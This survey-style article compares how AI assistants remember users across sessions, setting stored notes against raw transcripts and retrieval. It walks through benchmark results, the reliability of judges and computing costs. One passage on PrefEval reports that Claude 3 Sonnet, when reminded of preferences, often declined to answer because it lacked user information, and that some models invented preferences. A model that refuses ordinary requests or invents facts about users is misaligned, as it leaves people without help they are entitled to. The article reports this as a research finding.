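Most test scores don't distinguish facts that the note-writer never recorded from facts that the search failed to find, and only the first kind is lost through note-taking. Chen and colleagues separated the two for 60 questions about what a software agent had done, by having a strong model search everything each system had stored for the answer. SimpleMem, which compresses several turns into each note, still had the answer to 35% of the questions, while PlugMem, which keeps the raw record alongside its notes, had it for 98%. Yet PlugMem scored only 17% to 25% on the tests those questions came from, because its search seldom returned the right part of the record.

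Logs of an agent's clicks are probably harder to summarise than chats, so the 35% may be too pessimistic for a chat assistant. But search failures matter for chats too. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao stored LoCoMo's conversations as raw chunks, as extracted facts and as summaries, and tried three search methods on each. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method, which they call the dominant factor.

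### Seven memories for the same conversations

*Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026), released in August, compares seven ways of remembering the same conversations:

- full context, where the model reads everything
- truncation, which cuts the history short
- a running summary
- notes that the system only ever adds to
- fact slots, each of which holds the latest value of one fact, such as the user's city
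- BM25 keyword search over the transcript
- a hybrid of fact slots and keyword search

On 160 LoCoMo questions, keyword search scored 39.4% and full context 30.6%, although search used 98% fewer input tokens and cost 4.8% as much. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven, so the result shows only that search did about as well as full context. By the study's estimate, confirming that search is better than full context would take 360 to 430 questions, but search was clearly better than truncation.

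Full context was a fairly easy baseline to match in the August study. Fu and colleagues measured 84.2% for full context on LoCoMo with a newer model, so the August study probably used a weak answering model or a strict judge. A weak model also benefits most from a shorter input.

The fact slots scored lowest of all the memory methods on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The researchers had expected them to do well on facts that had changed, since a slot always holds the newest value. But on LongMemEval's 72 questions about such facts, slots scored 37.5% and search scored 73.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model had filled in the slots. When a 70-billion-parameter model filled them in instead, the score rose by 29.2 points, with 23 questions gained and 2 lost. If those were the same 72 questions, as the counts suggest, the larger model's slots scored about 67%, which closed roughly four-fifths of the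 gap to search without any change to the format.

The larger note-writing model cost 1.8 times as much as reading the full history, which defeats the purpose of a cheap memory. This part of the result may soon be outdated as small models trained for note-taking, such as Fei and colleagues', improve.

Keyword search had a serious weakness with questions that combine several facts. On LoCoMo's 281 questions of this type, it found only about 13% of the messages that contained the evidence. Searching by meaning helps, but it often misses some of the evidence. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (Sharma and Lall, 2026) used embeddings to shortlist 30 messages for each question. For questions of this type, the shortlist had at least some of the evidence 88.4% of the time but all of it only 42.8%.

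The August study found the same limit on 254 further LongMemEval questions about dates, several sessions, and things the user had never said. Full context did best, and keyword search trailed it by 10.2 points. Only the hybrid of slots and search showed no statistically significant difference from full context. The notes were the worst memory on their own, but they were apparently still useful alongside the transcript.

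### How much the model gets to read

The results of Sharma and Lall's main experiment were more favorable to notes. They published their predictions and analysis plan before running it, which is rare in this field. One version of their system stored raw messages, and the other stored facts that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from each message, with a supporting quotation and the period in which the fact held. Everything after that was the same, including the models that selected what to read and answered the questions. The test used 778 questions about five LoCoMo conversations that they had not used in development.

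With about 250 tokens to read per question, raw messages scored 77.0% and notes 77.5%. The planned test was whether raw messages scored at most 5 points below notes, and the data ruled out a deficit of more than 3 points. Sharma then regraded the answers on which the judge had favoured one system, without knowing which system had written each answer. After the regrading, notes led by 1.7 to 2.6 points, still within the 5-point margin.

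Notes had a larger lead when there was more room. Twenty notes gave 82.4%, compared with 77.6% for raw messages and 78.3% for the full conversation. But the raw-message version discarded anything its selector marked as irrelevant, so it often used far less text than the limit allowed. Sharma and Lall later tried a wider version, which reached 81.5%.

This differs greatly from An's result, in which chunks of transcript scored 16 points higher than notes. Part of the difference may come from how the notes were written. Sharma and Lall's model extracted facts from one message at a time, while An's read 40 turns at once and so had many more chances to skip something. An also told the judge to be strict, whereas Sharma and Lall used Mem0's lenient instructions, which make a judge more likely to accept a note that has lost a detail.

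*FlexA-Mem* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared keyword search over small pieces of transcript with A-MEM's linked notes on 440 LongMemEval questions, using different limits on the amount of text. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, keyword search scored 78.4% and A-MEM scored 52.0%. At 32,000 tokens, A-MEM was slightly ahead, with 88.6% to 85.9%.

Most of the first gap comes from the length of the retrieved passages rather than from note-taking. In this set-up, A-MEM used its notes to find passages and then showed the model the original text, in stretches of up to about 2,000 tokens, so only a couple fit into 4,000 tokens. A plain embedding search over the same long stretches did about as badly, at 54.8%. When space is short, shorter passages work better whether or not the system takes notes.

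The same experiments include a better measure of what notes lose. A model given only written records, each summarising a stretch of conversation in at most 80 words, scored 41.4% with 4,000 tokens and 70.5% with 16,000. Its score was the same with 32,000, presumably because every record already fitted. When the model also saw matching pieces of the original text, it scored 85.7%. The gap of about 15 points comes from answers that were missing from the records or present in a form the model couldn't use. Longer notes would lose less, because 80 words is a tight limit.

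### SoMem's notes and sources

SoMem, the document system that Fu and colleagues released in November 2026, avoids having to choose between notes and transcripts. The model writes notes and organises them as it likes, but each statement links to the messages behind it. An update works as follows:

1. A program saves the new messages as source records, which nobody can edit afterwards.
2. The model reads them along with its existing notes, and writes or revises documents on topics of its choosing. It gives each statement a date and links to its sources.
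3. The model copies lasting preferences and standing instructions into Core, a small file with a size limit.
4. The program checks that the sources are unchanged, that every link leads somewhere and that Core isn't too long. If a check fails, it rejects the edit and keeps the previous version.
5. From the accepted documents, the program builds a timeline, an index of links and a list of the newest paragraphs.

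The last step saves the model from having to record the same change in several places. For the invented user who took up fish, the document on food might contain:

```
# Food
Was vegetarian when she asked for quick dinners.
  Date: 2026-05-12. Source: first message of that day.
Has started eating fish.
  Date: 2026-09-20. Source: second message of that day.
```

When the user asks a question, the model starts with Core, the newest paragraphs and a list of files. It can then search by keyword or embedding, open documents and follow links to the original messages, for up to 20 rounds on LoCoMo. If the user wants a dinner idea and the notes don't make clear whether she eats chicken, the model can read what she wrote in September. The program checks only the form of the notes, so a false statement with a working link still passes.

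Fu and colleagues compared SoMem with other systems, using GPT-6 Luna both to write the notes and to answer the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions and LongMemEval's 500. E-mem, another research system, reconstructs the relevant episodes from the original conversation before it answers.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 84.2 | 65.8 |
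| A-MEM | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Mem0 | 80.3 | 72.8 |
| LightMem | 78.0 | 74.5 |
| E-mem | 86.3 | 65.2 |
| SoMem | 89.0 | 76.5 |

Using Mem0's notes instead of the full conversation lowered scores by 4 points on LoCoMo but raised them by 7 points on LongMemEval, whose histories are several times longer. The notes must have left things out on LongMemEval too, but GPT-6 Luna, which ran without extended reasoning, seems to have missed even more when it had to find facts in 115,000 tokens. On questions about time, it scored 42.1% with the full history, 62.4% with Mem0 and 73.3% with SoMem.

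On questions about what the assistant had said, such as which restaurant it had recommended, full context scored 96.4%, Mem0 76.8% and LightMem 25.0%. A note-writer that looks for facts about the user tends to skip the assistant's messages. SoMem, which keeps them, scored 99.1%.

However, SoMem was weak on changed facts, scoring 77.6% compared with 91.0% for Mem0 and 92.3% for full context. Its documents and sources both preserve old facts, so the model has more chances to pick up an outdated one. Switching to DeepSeek V4 Flash for both writing and answering raised SoMem's score on changed facts to 91.0%, with an overall score of 90.2%.

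### What happens without the sources

To find out which parts of SoMem mattered, Fu and colleagues hid them one at a time and asked all the LoCoMo questions again.

| What the model could use | All questions | Single facts | Combining sessions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 89.0 | 94.5 | 83.3 | 88.2 |
| No topic documents | 86.0 | 92.5 | 77.0 | 85.7 |
| No source records | 80.3 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
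| No Core | 89.0 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 89.4 |

Hiding the sources lowered SoMem's score by 8.6 points, and hiding the notes lowered it by 2.9. Both drops are larger than chance would explain. Without its sources, SoMem did no better than Mem0.

The notes and the original messages helped with different questions. Without the original messages, the model lost about 11 points on questions about single facts and 10 on questions about time, but almost nothing on questions that combine information from several sessions. Without the notes, it lost 6 points on questions that combine sessions. This fits the August study, where keyword search missed most of the evidence for such questions. A topic document gathers facts scattered across sessions, while the original messages keep details such as an exact date or a restaurant's name.

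The experiment probably overstates how much information is lost in notes. Fu and colleagues hid the sources only after the model had finished writing its notes, so the model did not need to copy every detail while it could link to the original. If it had been told that it would have only its notes, it might have written fuller ones. Hiding Core made no difference overall, but LoCoMo hardly tests preferences, so this result is weak evidence on whether an assistant needs a list of preferences in every prompt.

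Repeated searching also accounts for some of the improvement. The model still scored 86.0% when it could search only the source records, slightly more than when it read the whole conversation. In a smaller test on 100 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna, a single keyword search of the sources scored 64%, reading the full conversation 89% and SoMem 94%. A developer who wants better answers from a transcript could start by letting the model search more than once before adding notes.

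A second system with both notes and originals gave a similar result. *APDMem* (Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) stores each session as a summary and the raw messages, and creates lists of key facts and turn-by-turn notes on demand. The model starts with the summaries and opens more detailed layers only when it needs them. With GPT-4.1 on LongMemEval, the system scored 87.8%. The score fell to 82.6% without the raw messages, to 84.6% without the key facts and to 87.4% without the turn-by-turn notes. Of the three layers tested, the raw messages contributed most to the score, although the model opened them in only a fifth of its lookups.

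Huang and colleagues compared 11 memory designs and found a similar result. With each of three answering models, the best design on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval combined a graph of people and things with a search of text chunks. It beat plain embedding search by 6 to 15 points but was many times slower.

Together, these experiments provide fairly strong evidence for keeping the original messages wherever privacy allows and using notes as a guide to them. They show much less clearly how good notes could be on their own.

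### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Reported scores for Mem0 on LoCoMo vary widely. The table lists results from four papers, each beside that paper's own score for a model that read the full conversation.

| Measured by | Answering model | Mem0 | Full conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | 57.7 | 92.9 | −35.2 |
| *ContextFact* | GPT-4.1-mini | 62.1 | 84.0 | −21.9 |
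| Sharma and Lall, 3 notes | GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 78.3 | −9.8 |
| Sharma and Lall, 20 notes | GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 78.3 | +0.4 |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 80.3 | 84.2 | −3.9 |

Mem0 scored about 68% in its own first published tests, below the 73% scored with the full conversation in context, as its competitor Zep pointed out. Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks 2026* (2026) reports 92.5%.

Part of the gap between 57.7% and 80.3% comes from LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, which Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit kept and Fu and colleagues dropped. Even if Mem0 had got all 446 wrong, dropping them would raise its score only from 57.7% to 74.4%, so the remaining 6 points or more must come from something else. The model that wrote the notes is an obvious candidate. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used the very small GPT-5-nano on a low reasoning setting, and the August study showed how much a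 small note-writing model can lower scores.

The number of notes the model reads also matters. Sharma and Lall raised Mem0's score by 10 points just by letting the model read 20 notes instead of 3. Depending on the set-up, the same product loses a third of the answers or none, so these differences don't measure the loss from note-taking in general.

Papers also differ in how they judge answers. *SmartSearch* (2026) warns that differences in judge models, instructions, metrics and subsets of questions threaten any comparison between papers. According to *Synthius-Mem* (2026), some groups count shared words, one uses a five-point scale, and Mem0 tells its judge to be generous. Fu and colleagues similarly told their LoCoMo judge to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Such generous grading can hide the loss of details from notes. Penfield Labs' *We audited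 LoCoMo* (2026) found that the benchmark's judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

The same audit found 99 errors in the answer key for the 1,540 questions. A strict judge would therefore give a system that got everything right about 93.6%, which is not far above Mem0's latest figure. Some other questions hardly test memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the example of a question about a character's financial status. The expected answer is "Middle-class or wealthy", although the character never mentions his income.

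LongMemEval has the same problems. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, gave several answering models the same stored memory and retrieved text, and their scores ranged from 93 to 479 out of 500, though the models also differed in their tools and other context. Judging one set of saved answers a second time changed three verdicts, which is more than the gap between some leading systems. The averaging method can also make a percentage misleading. Mastra, another memory product, reports 94.87% by averaging its scores across question types, but it answered 468 of 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%.

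Better tests would help only if developers used them. Huang and colleagues surveyed 52 memory systems and found that LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62% of benchmark use. Half the systems had been tested on only one benchmark and had no reported efficiency results.

### What would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would change only the text in the store. The same model would answer the same questions from notes, from the transcript, and from notes linked to the transcript, with the same number of tokens to read and the same number of searches. The experiments by An and by Sharma and Lall came close to this, but their main note-writer was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The test needs notes written by a current frontier model as well as a cheap one, because the writer's quality seems to matter a lot. It also needs several limits on how much the answering model can read, since the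 ranking of the three formats can reverse between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

The researchers would check each store for the answer before any search, as Chen and colleagues did. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) recommends reporting this retention rate beside every recall score, because no search can find what the store no longer contains. A model told that it couldn't go back to the source would write the notes that must stand alone, which would remove the main doubt about SoMem's ablation. Sharma and Lall's published plan and blind human grading would also be worth copying, preferably with graders who hadn't built one of the systems.

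The questions would have to change most, with many more like "What should I cook tonight?", which give a search little to match. If a good model's notes came within a few points of the transcript on ordinary requests, accuracy would be little reason to keep years of private messages. If the notes still fell 10 or 15 points short, an assistant that stored only notes would lose much of what its users had told it.

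## Whether notes make the assistant consistent across sessions

An assistant can correctly state that a user is vegetarian and still suggest chicken when she asks what to cook. To be consistent across sessions, it needs three separate abilities: recall (stating a fact when asked), preference following (acting on the fact without a reminder), and updating (revising or dropping the fact once it has changed).

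Notes help most directly with recall, because they put the fact back in the prompt. The other two abilities also depend on how the answering model uses that fact. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that all ten models it checked could recite every preference they had about a user, so their errors came mainly from misjudging when to apply them. *TellOnce* (2026) found the same problem in coding assistants, which can still violate a user's correction after it has been stored, retrieved and put in the prompt. It calls this the access–compliance gap. In OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT also scores higher on recall than on preference following.

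### Acting on a preference unasked

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether models follow users' preferences. It has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a preference and a later question, on 20 everyday topics. Each preference comes in three forms, one explicit and two that emerge during a dialogue, which makes 3,000 pairs in total. In one example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. A generic answer would probably include jazz clubs, so the model has to remember her preference in order to leave them out.

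Between the preference and the question, Zhao and colleagues inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chats from a public collection. The models read all of this and had no notes. An answer counted as correct if it was helpful and didn't violate the preference. Claude 3 Sonnet graded the answers, and a manual check of 200 verdicts found errors in 5%.

Accuracy was about 80% when the question came straight after an explicit preference, but fell below 30% after five unrelated turns. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most models scored under 10%. Every model's context window could easily hold 3,000 tokens, so lack of space didn't cause the drop.

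The simplest remedy was to add a sentence before the question, asking the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on restaurant questions for three of the strongest models in the test.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
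| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, o1-preview could find the preference almost every time, but without the reminder it followed the preference in only one answer out of seven. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same problem at ten turns. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped Gemini, presumably because the model couldn't find the preference at all.

Retrieval helps the assistant find the relevant preference. When Zhao and colleagues searched the conversation by embedding and put the five most similar exchanges in the prompt, most models did better than with any other method. In a multiple-choice version with about 84,000 tokens of history, one of the Claude 3 models chose correctly 53% of the time unaided, 82% with the reminder and 81% with retrieval. However, PrefEval probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the surrounding chats are unrelated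 to the question and the preference stands out.

Reminders also had side effects. Some models made up preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. Training worked better for one small model, Mistral 7B. After being trained on 80% of the topics, it followed preferences on the other topics better than it had with retrieval, and it needed no reminder.

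### What has changed since PrefEval

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than PrefEval did, on a harder benchmark called RealPref, which first appeared in March 2026. RealPref has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3.

RealPref presents users' preferences in four ways, from a direct statement to hints spread over several sessions. In one example of such hints, a user says he is willing to try the gym, later admits that he can't stick to it, and finally says he has joined a dance class and loves it. A model that recommends exercise should infer that he prefers group classes, although he never says so.

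GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did noticeably better than the other models when they had to write their own answers. Both still did worse as the preferences became less explicit and with each increase in history length, from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Llama and the larger Qwen model showed no clear decline with less explicit preferences. Guo and colleagues suggest that such models weren't acting on preferences in the first place, so it made little difference how the user expressed them.

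In another format, the model judges whether a single suggestion suits the user, and guessing would score 50%. With hints spread over several sessions and a history of about 37,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% on a sample of these questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 67.9%. The hints are clear enough to answer from, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered more than 95% of such questions correctly when it read only the relevant conversations.

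Multiple-choice scores are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 56.3% of RealPref's four-option questions right without seeing any conversation, probably because the option that suits the user often looks different from the other three. PersonaMem v2 may have a similar weakness, since one model in Lu and colleagues' experiments scored 44.6% on it with no memory.

Three of each user's 13 preferences never come up in the conversations, so the model has to infer them from the others. All the models did worse on these three. With a reminder, most models scored higher on them than they had on ordinary preferences without one, but the two GPT-5 models did not. Some of the expected inferences are weak. One user likes street food, quirky guesthouses and unusual make-up, and the expected inference is that she dislikes blockbuster films. It may be more sensible for an assistant to wait until she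 mentions films than to guess.

### Notes and full conversations, ability by ability

BEAM is better than the two earlier benchmarks for comparing notes with the full conversation, because it scores ten abilities separately. Neither of the others was designed mainly for that. Fu and colleagues used BEAM's shortest histories, of about 100,000 tokens, in their November 2026 comparison. They again ran every system with GPT-6 Luna, so the differences between systems come mostly from how each one stores and retrieves information.

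| Ability | Full conversation | Mem0 | SoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a fact | 82.9 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Combining sessions | 50.3 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| Time | 41.3 | 28.8 | 53.8 |
| Changed facts | 50.0 | 58.8 | 48.8 |
| Contradictions | 25.6 | 30.0 | 36.6 |
| Order of events | 37.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 |
| Following instructions | 56.3 | 68.1 | 73.8 |
| Following preferences | 84.4 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| Summarising | 49.1 | 35.7 | 45.9 |
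| Declining to answer | 32.5 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| Overall | 50.9 | 49.0 | 54.0 |

Each ability has only 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 points. Mem0 beats the full conversation by just one question on preferences and by three or four on changed facts, but it loses by about eight on extracting facts.

The other memory systems in the comparison help show which differences are real. All seven did worse than the full conversation at extracting facts, and all but E-mem, which goes back to the original conversation, did better at following instructions, such as how to format answers. These two patterns are probably not due to chance. The evidence is weaker for changed facts, where Mem0 was the only system that beat the full conversation, and it came slightly behind on LongMemEval.

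LongMemEval also has 30 questions about preferences, and the choice of memory system mattered far more on these. GPT-6 Luna scored 53.3% with the full history, 73.3% with Mem0 and 86.7% with LightMem, but only 30.0% with A-MEM's linked notes and 26.7% with E-mem. Notes can help a model follow preferences, but some kinds work worse than giving it the full history.

### Why a short list can help

The model follows instructions better with Mem0's notes than with the full conversation, even though the notes leave out many of the conversation's facts. One likely reason is that a note is placed in the prompt for the current question, so it stays close to the question as the history grows. Guo and colleagues compared two histories of 142,000 tokens that contained the same information about the user. One had the unrelated chats scattered throughout, and the other had most of them at the end, which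 put the user's information further from the question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse with the second history.

A list of preferences may also work like PrefEval's reminder. An entry such as "Dislikes jazz" is more obviously there for the model to use than a remark about jazz in the middle of an old chat. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet followed a preference more reliably when the user had stated other, unrelated preferences too. They suspect that each additional preference makes the model treat all of them as requirements.

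Notes can also state a preference that the model would otherwise have to infer. Guo and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the larger Qwen model had the full history in its prompt, followed by either retrieved messages or Mem0's notes. The score, from 1 to 5, measures how well the answer took the preference into account. For directly stated preferences, messages and notes scored about the same (4.45 and 4.48). For preferences that emerged over several sessions, messages scored 3.70 and notes 4.29. The gym user's three remarks are hard to interpret separately, but a single note can record that he gave up the gym and prefers dance classes. Guo and colleagues didn't report whether the suggestions suited the user.

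The list helps only with the facts it includes. If the note-writer missed a nut allergy, a prompt full of other preferences could make things worse by drawing the model's attention elsewhere.

A list of notes doesn't guarantee that the assistant will do the same thing every time. In their VitaBench 2.0 experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the assistant each of 771 tasks four times. With one of the two answering models, the assistant using Mem0's notes succeeded at least once on 57% of tasks but all four times on only 6%. With the full history, the figures were 59% and 13%. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model having to work out the user's choice again on every attempt when it has only a summary, which a note with the exact product and address makes unnecessary. With their own notes, which a trained model writes for each request, the assistant succeeded all four times on 13%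 of tasks, the same as with the full history. But even with a correct profile of the user's preferences it did so on only 12%, so much of the inconsistency must come from carrying out the task.

### When facts change

Notes should be easier to update than transcripts, since a system can correct or delete a note but a transcript keeps everything the user ever said. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Recall to Forgetting* with Memora, a benchmark in which facts change often. A simulator sets which facts each of ten invented professionals tells the assistant and which they later change or withdraw, and models then write conversations to match. The simulator records every change, so the researchers know which facts are true when they ask a question.

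The shortest version covers a week and averages 155 conversations per user. The longest covers three months, with 1,991 conversations and 1,171 additions, updates and deletions. It has about 22 conversations a day, far more than most people have, so it may be closer to several years of ordinary use.

Memora has 600 questions of three kinds. Remembering questions ask for stored information, such as a summary of a project. Reasoning questions require a calculation, such as how much of a budget is left. Recommending questions ask for suggestions, such as a film for someone who used to love Christopher Nolan's work but has grown bored with it.

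Most tests check only whether an answer includes the right facts. Memora also checks whether it leaves out the old ones:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ · (1 − FAA))

λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

MPA is the share of required facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. N_presence and N_forget are the numbers of required and outdated facts for that question. If a question has three required facts and two outdated ones, λ is 0.4. An answer with all three required facts and one outdated fact then scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An answer that includes all five facts still scores 0.6, so the penalty is fairly mild. Three models judge each fact by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human verdicts 88.3% of the time.

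Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems and four models that read as much of the history as fitted in their context windows. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of them. LangMem and MemoBase are two more systems that store notes about the user.

| System | Remembering: week | 3 months | Recommending: week | 3 months | Reasoning: week | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
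| GPT-5.2, reading the history | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| A-MEM | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 | 30.0 | 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 1.0 |

Notes helped a lot with remembering, but this advantage shrank as the number of changes grew, and Mem0's score fell by half. For recommendations, MemoBase was best after a week. After three months, GPT-5.2 did better than all six memory systems by reading as much of the history as fit in its context window. Uddin and colleagues suggest that a model can infer a user's tastes fairly well from the conversations still in its context window.

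The penalties for outdated facts suggest that the six memory systems failed to forget them. These penalties reduced the systems' credit for including the right facts by about an eighth after a week and by nearly three-tenths after three months. The penalties shrank for the models that read the history directly, but only because old facts no longer fitted in the context window.

The researchers also examined 75 wrong answers from the best memory system for each kind of question. Outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the assistant recommended a historical biography. In the remembering and reasoning questions, the main problem was that the system retrieved only some of the facts it needed.

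All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to answer, while the models that read the history directly were much stronger. Memora is therefore better evidence that stale notes accumulate than that notes are worse than transcripts. A stronger answering model might ignore more of the outdated notes, at least those with dates.

### Changes that the user never states

Memora's users tell the assistant when something changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when they don't. One invented user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but she tells the assistant only about the new job. The benchmark has 4,245 five-option questions about 360 invented users, each with six months of conversations.

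The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, so the low scores are partly due to how the questions were chosen. When a preference had changed, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the old preference, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance.

In a smaller experiment with 200 questions and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 scored 63.5% when given the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. So the models could act on the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it.

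The two models scored lower when they answered from notes they had taken on the relevant conversations than when they read the conversations themselves. With notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, despite being instructed to record changed preferences. A model that doesn't recognise a change when taking notes can't record it, and the notes may also leave out the clue that would have let the answering model infer the change.

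It's unclear whether an assistant should make these inferences. To make the benchmark realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in several related preferences, so an assistant that revised its notes after every new job or house move would often be wrong. It would do better to ask the user whether she still likes Socratic discussion, but asking earns no credit on a multiple-choice test.

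### Real users over months

Li and colleagues studied real people for three months, but the participants filled in surveys and didn't use an assistant. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday life in *JARVIS-Bench*. They collected 28 to 44 days of diary entries from 42 people, about subjects such as food, work, exercise and mood, and asked 54 models to predict each person's answers to 100 questions about their preferences. Given the whole diary, the best model got 55.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing. However, about half the diary events were synthetic additions, and the participants never chatted with the models, so they couldn't correct a wrong impression.

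Studies in which people use an assistant with memory have been short. *Tailored to you* (2026) has the right design, because it randomly gave people a chatbot with no memory, one with summaries of their earlier sessions, or one with a summary of a questionnaire. But participants talked to it for only five days, which is too short for many preferences to change. The study in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) also lasted five days, and many participants dropped out early. In a 14-day trial of a companion chatbot, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found average helpfulness ratings rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. People also got used to the chatbot during the trial, so its memory may not be the reason ratings rose.

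Model judges are a poor substitute for these users. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two answers a real user preferred only 58.1% of the time, and automatic judges favoured answers based on memory more often than the users did. PrefEval and RealPref rely on model judges for open answers. Their judges have the easier task of checking a stated preference against a rubric, but a high score still doesn't mean the user would have liked the answer.

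No test has yet measured how often people have to repeat themselves after six months with an assistant that takes notes, compared with one that searches their old chats or remembers nothing. It is also unknown how many of their notes would be out of date by then, or how many of those they would notice. A provider could estimate some of this from its own records, with users' consent, by counting how often people restate something already in their notes or correct an answer that relied on an outdated note. The count would miss people who ignored a bad answer without correcting it.

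## What notes cost in computing and time

Writing notes uses computing power whether or not the user ever needs them, because a model has to process each conversation before the next request arrives. Rereading old conversations requires no processing in advance, but a lot for every question. Which approach uses less computing power depends on how often and how soon the user comes back.

### Where the cost falls

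Notes cost something at five points.

- Extraction. For each LongMemEval history of about 101,600 tokens, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's note-writing model read some 245,000 tokens and wrote 83,000, for 4.35 cents. The finished notes came to only 2,900 tokens, so most of the output was presumably reasoning.
- Consolidation. Comparing new notes with old ones can cost more than writing them. On LongMemEval with GPT-5.6 Luna, *Memory Tax* (2026) counted 29.3 million tokens for A-MEM to build its notes and another 145 million to maintain them. SimpleMem needed 38.5 million to build, listed no maintenance, and reached the same accuracy of 84.0%.
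- Storage. Embedding all 103,183 notes from Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's 500 histories cost less than four cents. Sizes vary, though. Chhikara and colleagues measured 7,000 tokens of Mem0 notes per LoCoMo conversation and over 600,000 tokens in Zep's graph, which is more than 20 times the conversation itself.
- Retrieval. A search by embedding needs no language model and usually takes well under a second. Systems that call a model at this point, for instance to pick out the names in a question, are generally much slower, according to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026).
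- The prompt. An application sends the notes again with every message, so a 600-token list adds 18,000 tokens to a chat of 30 messages, before any discount.

Extracting and consolidating notes usually takes the most computing and time. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of health assistants, most methods used most of their tokens to build the memory, and some took over five times as long to build as a plain search index. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) counted 1.6 million tokens for A-MEM to build its LoCoMo notes, 1.8 million for Mem0 and 3.0 million for MemoryOS. The choice of note-writing model can matter more than the design, since a strong model may cost 1.8 times as much as reading the full history.

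### Mem0 against the full history

A March 2026 study by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compares the accuracy and cost of the two approaches. GPT-5-mini answered each question from either 20 of Mem0's notes or the full dated conversation. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also answered from the full conversations. GPT-5-mini then graded every answer three times, and the majority grade was used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

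| Test | Average history (tokens) | Notes, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |

With notes, GPT-5-mini scored 33 to 35 points lower on the two tests of factual recall, but only 7 points lower on PersonaMem v2, which tests preferences. A lasting preference is easier to state in one line than a sequence of dated events. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit write that notes did "just as well" on PersonaMem v2, but this is true only compared with GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker reader.

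They give three LongMemEval questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly from the full history and wrongly from notes:

- How many days passed between a visit to the museum MoMA and an exhibition at the Met? The note said that the user was interested in "art-themed day trips", without dates. The model answered zero days instead of seven.
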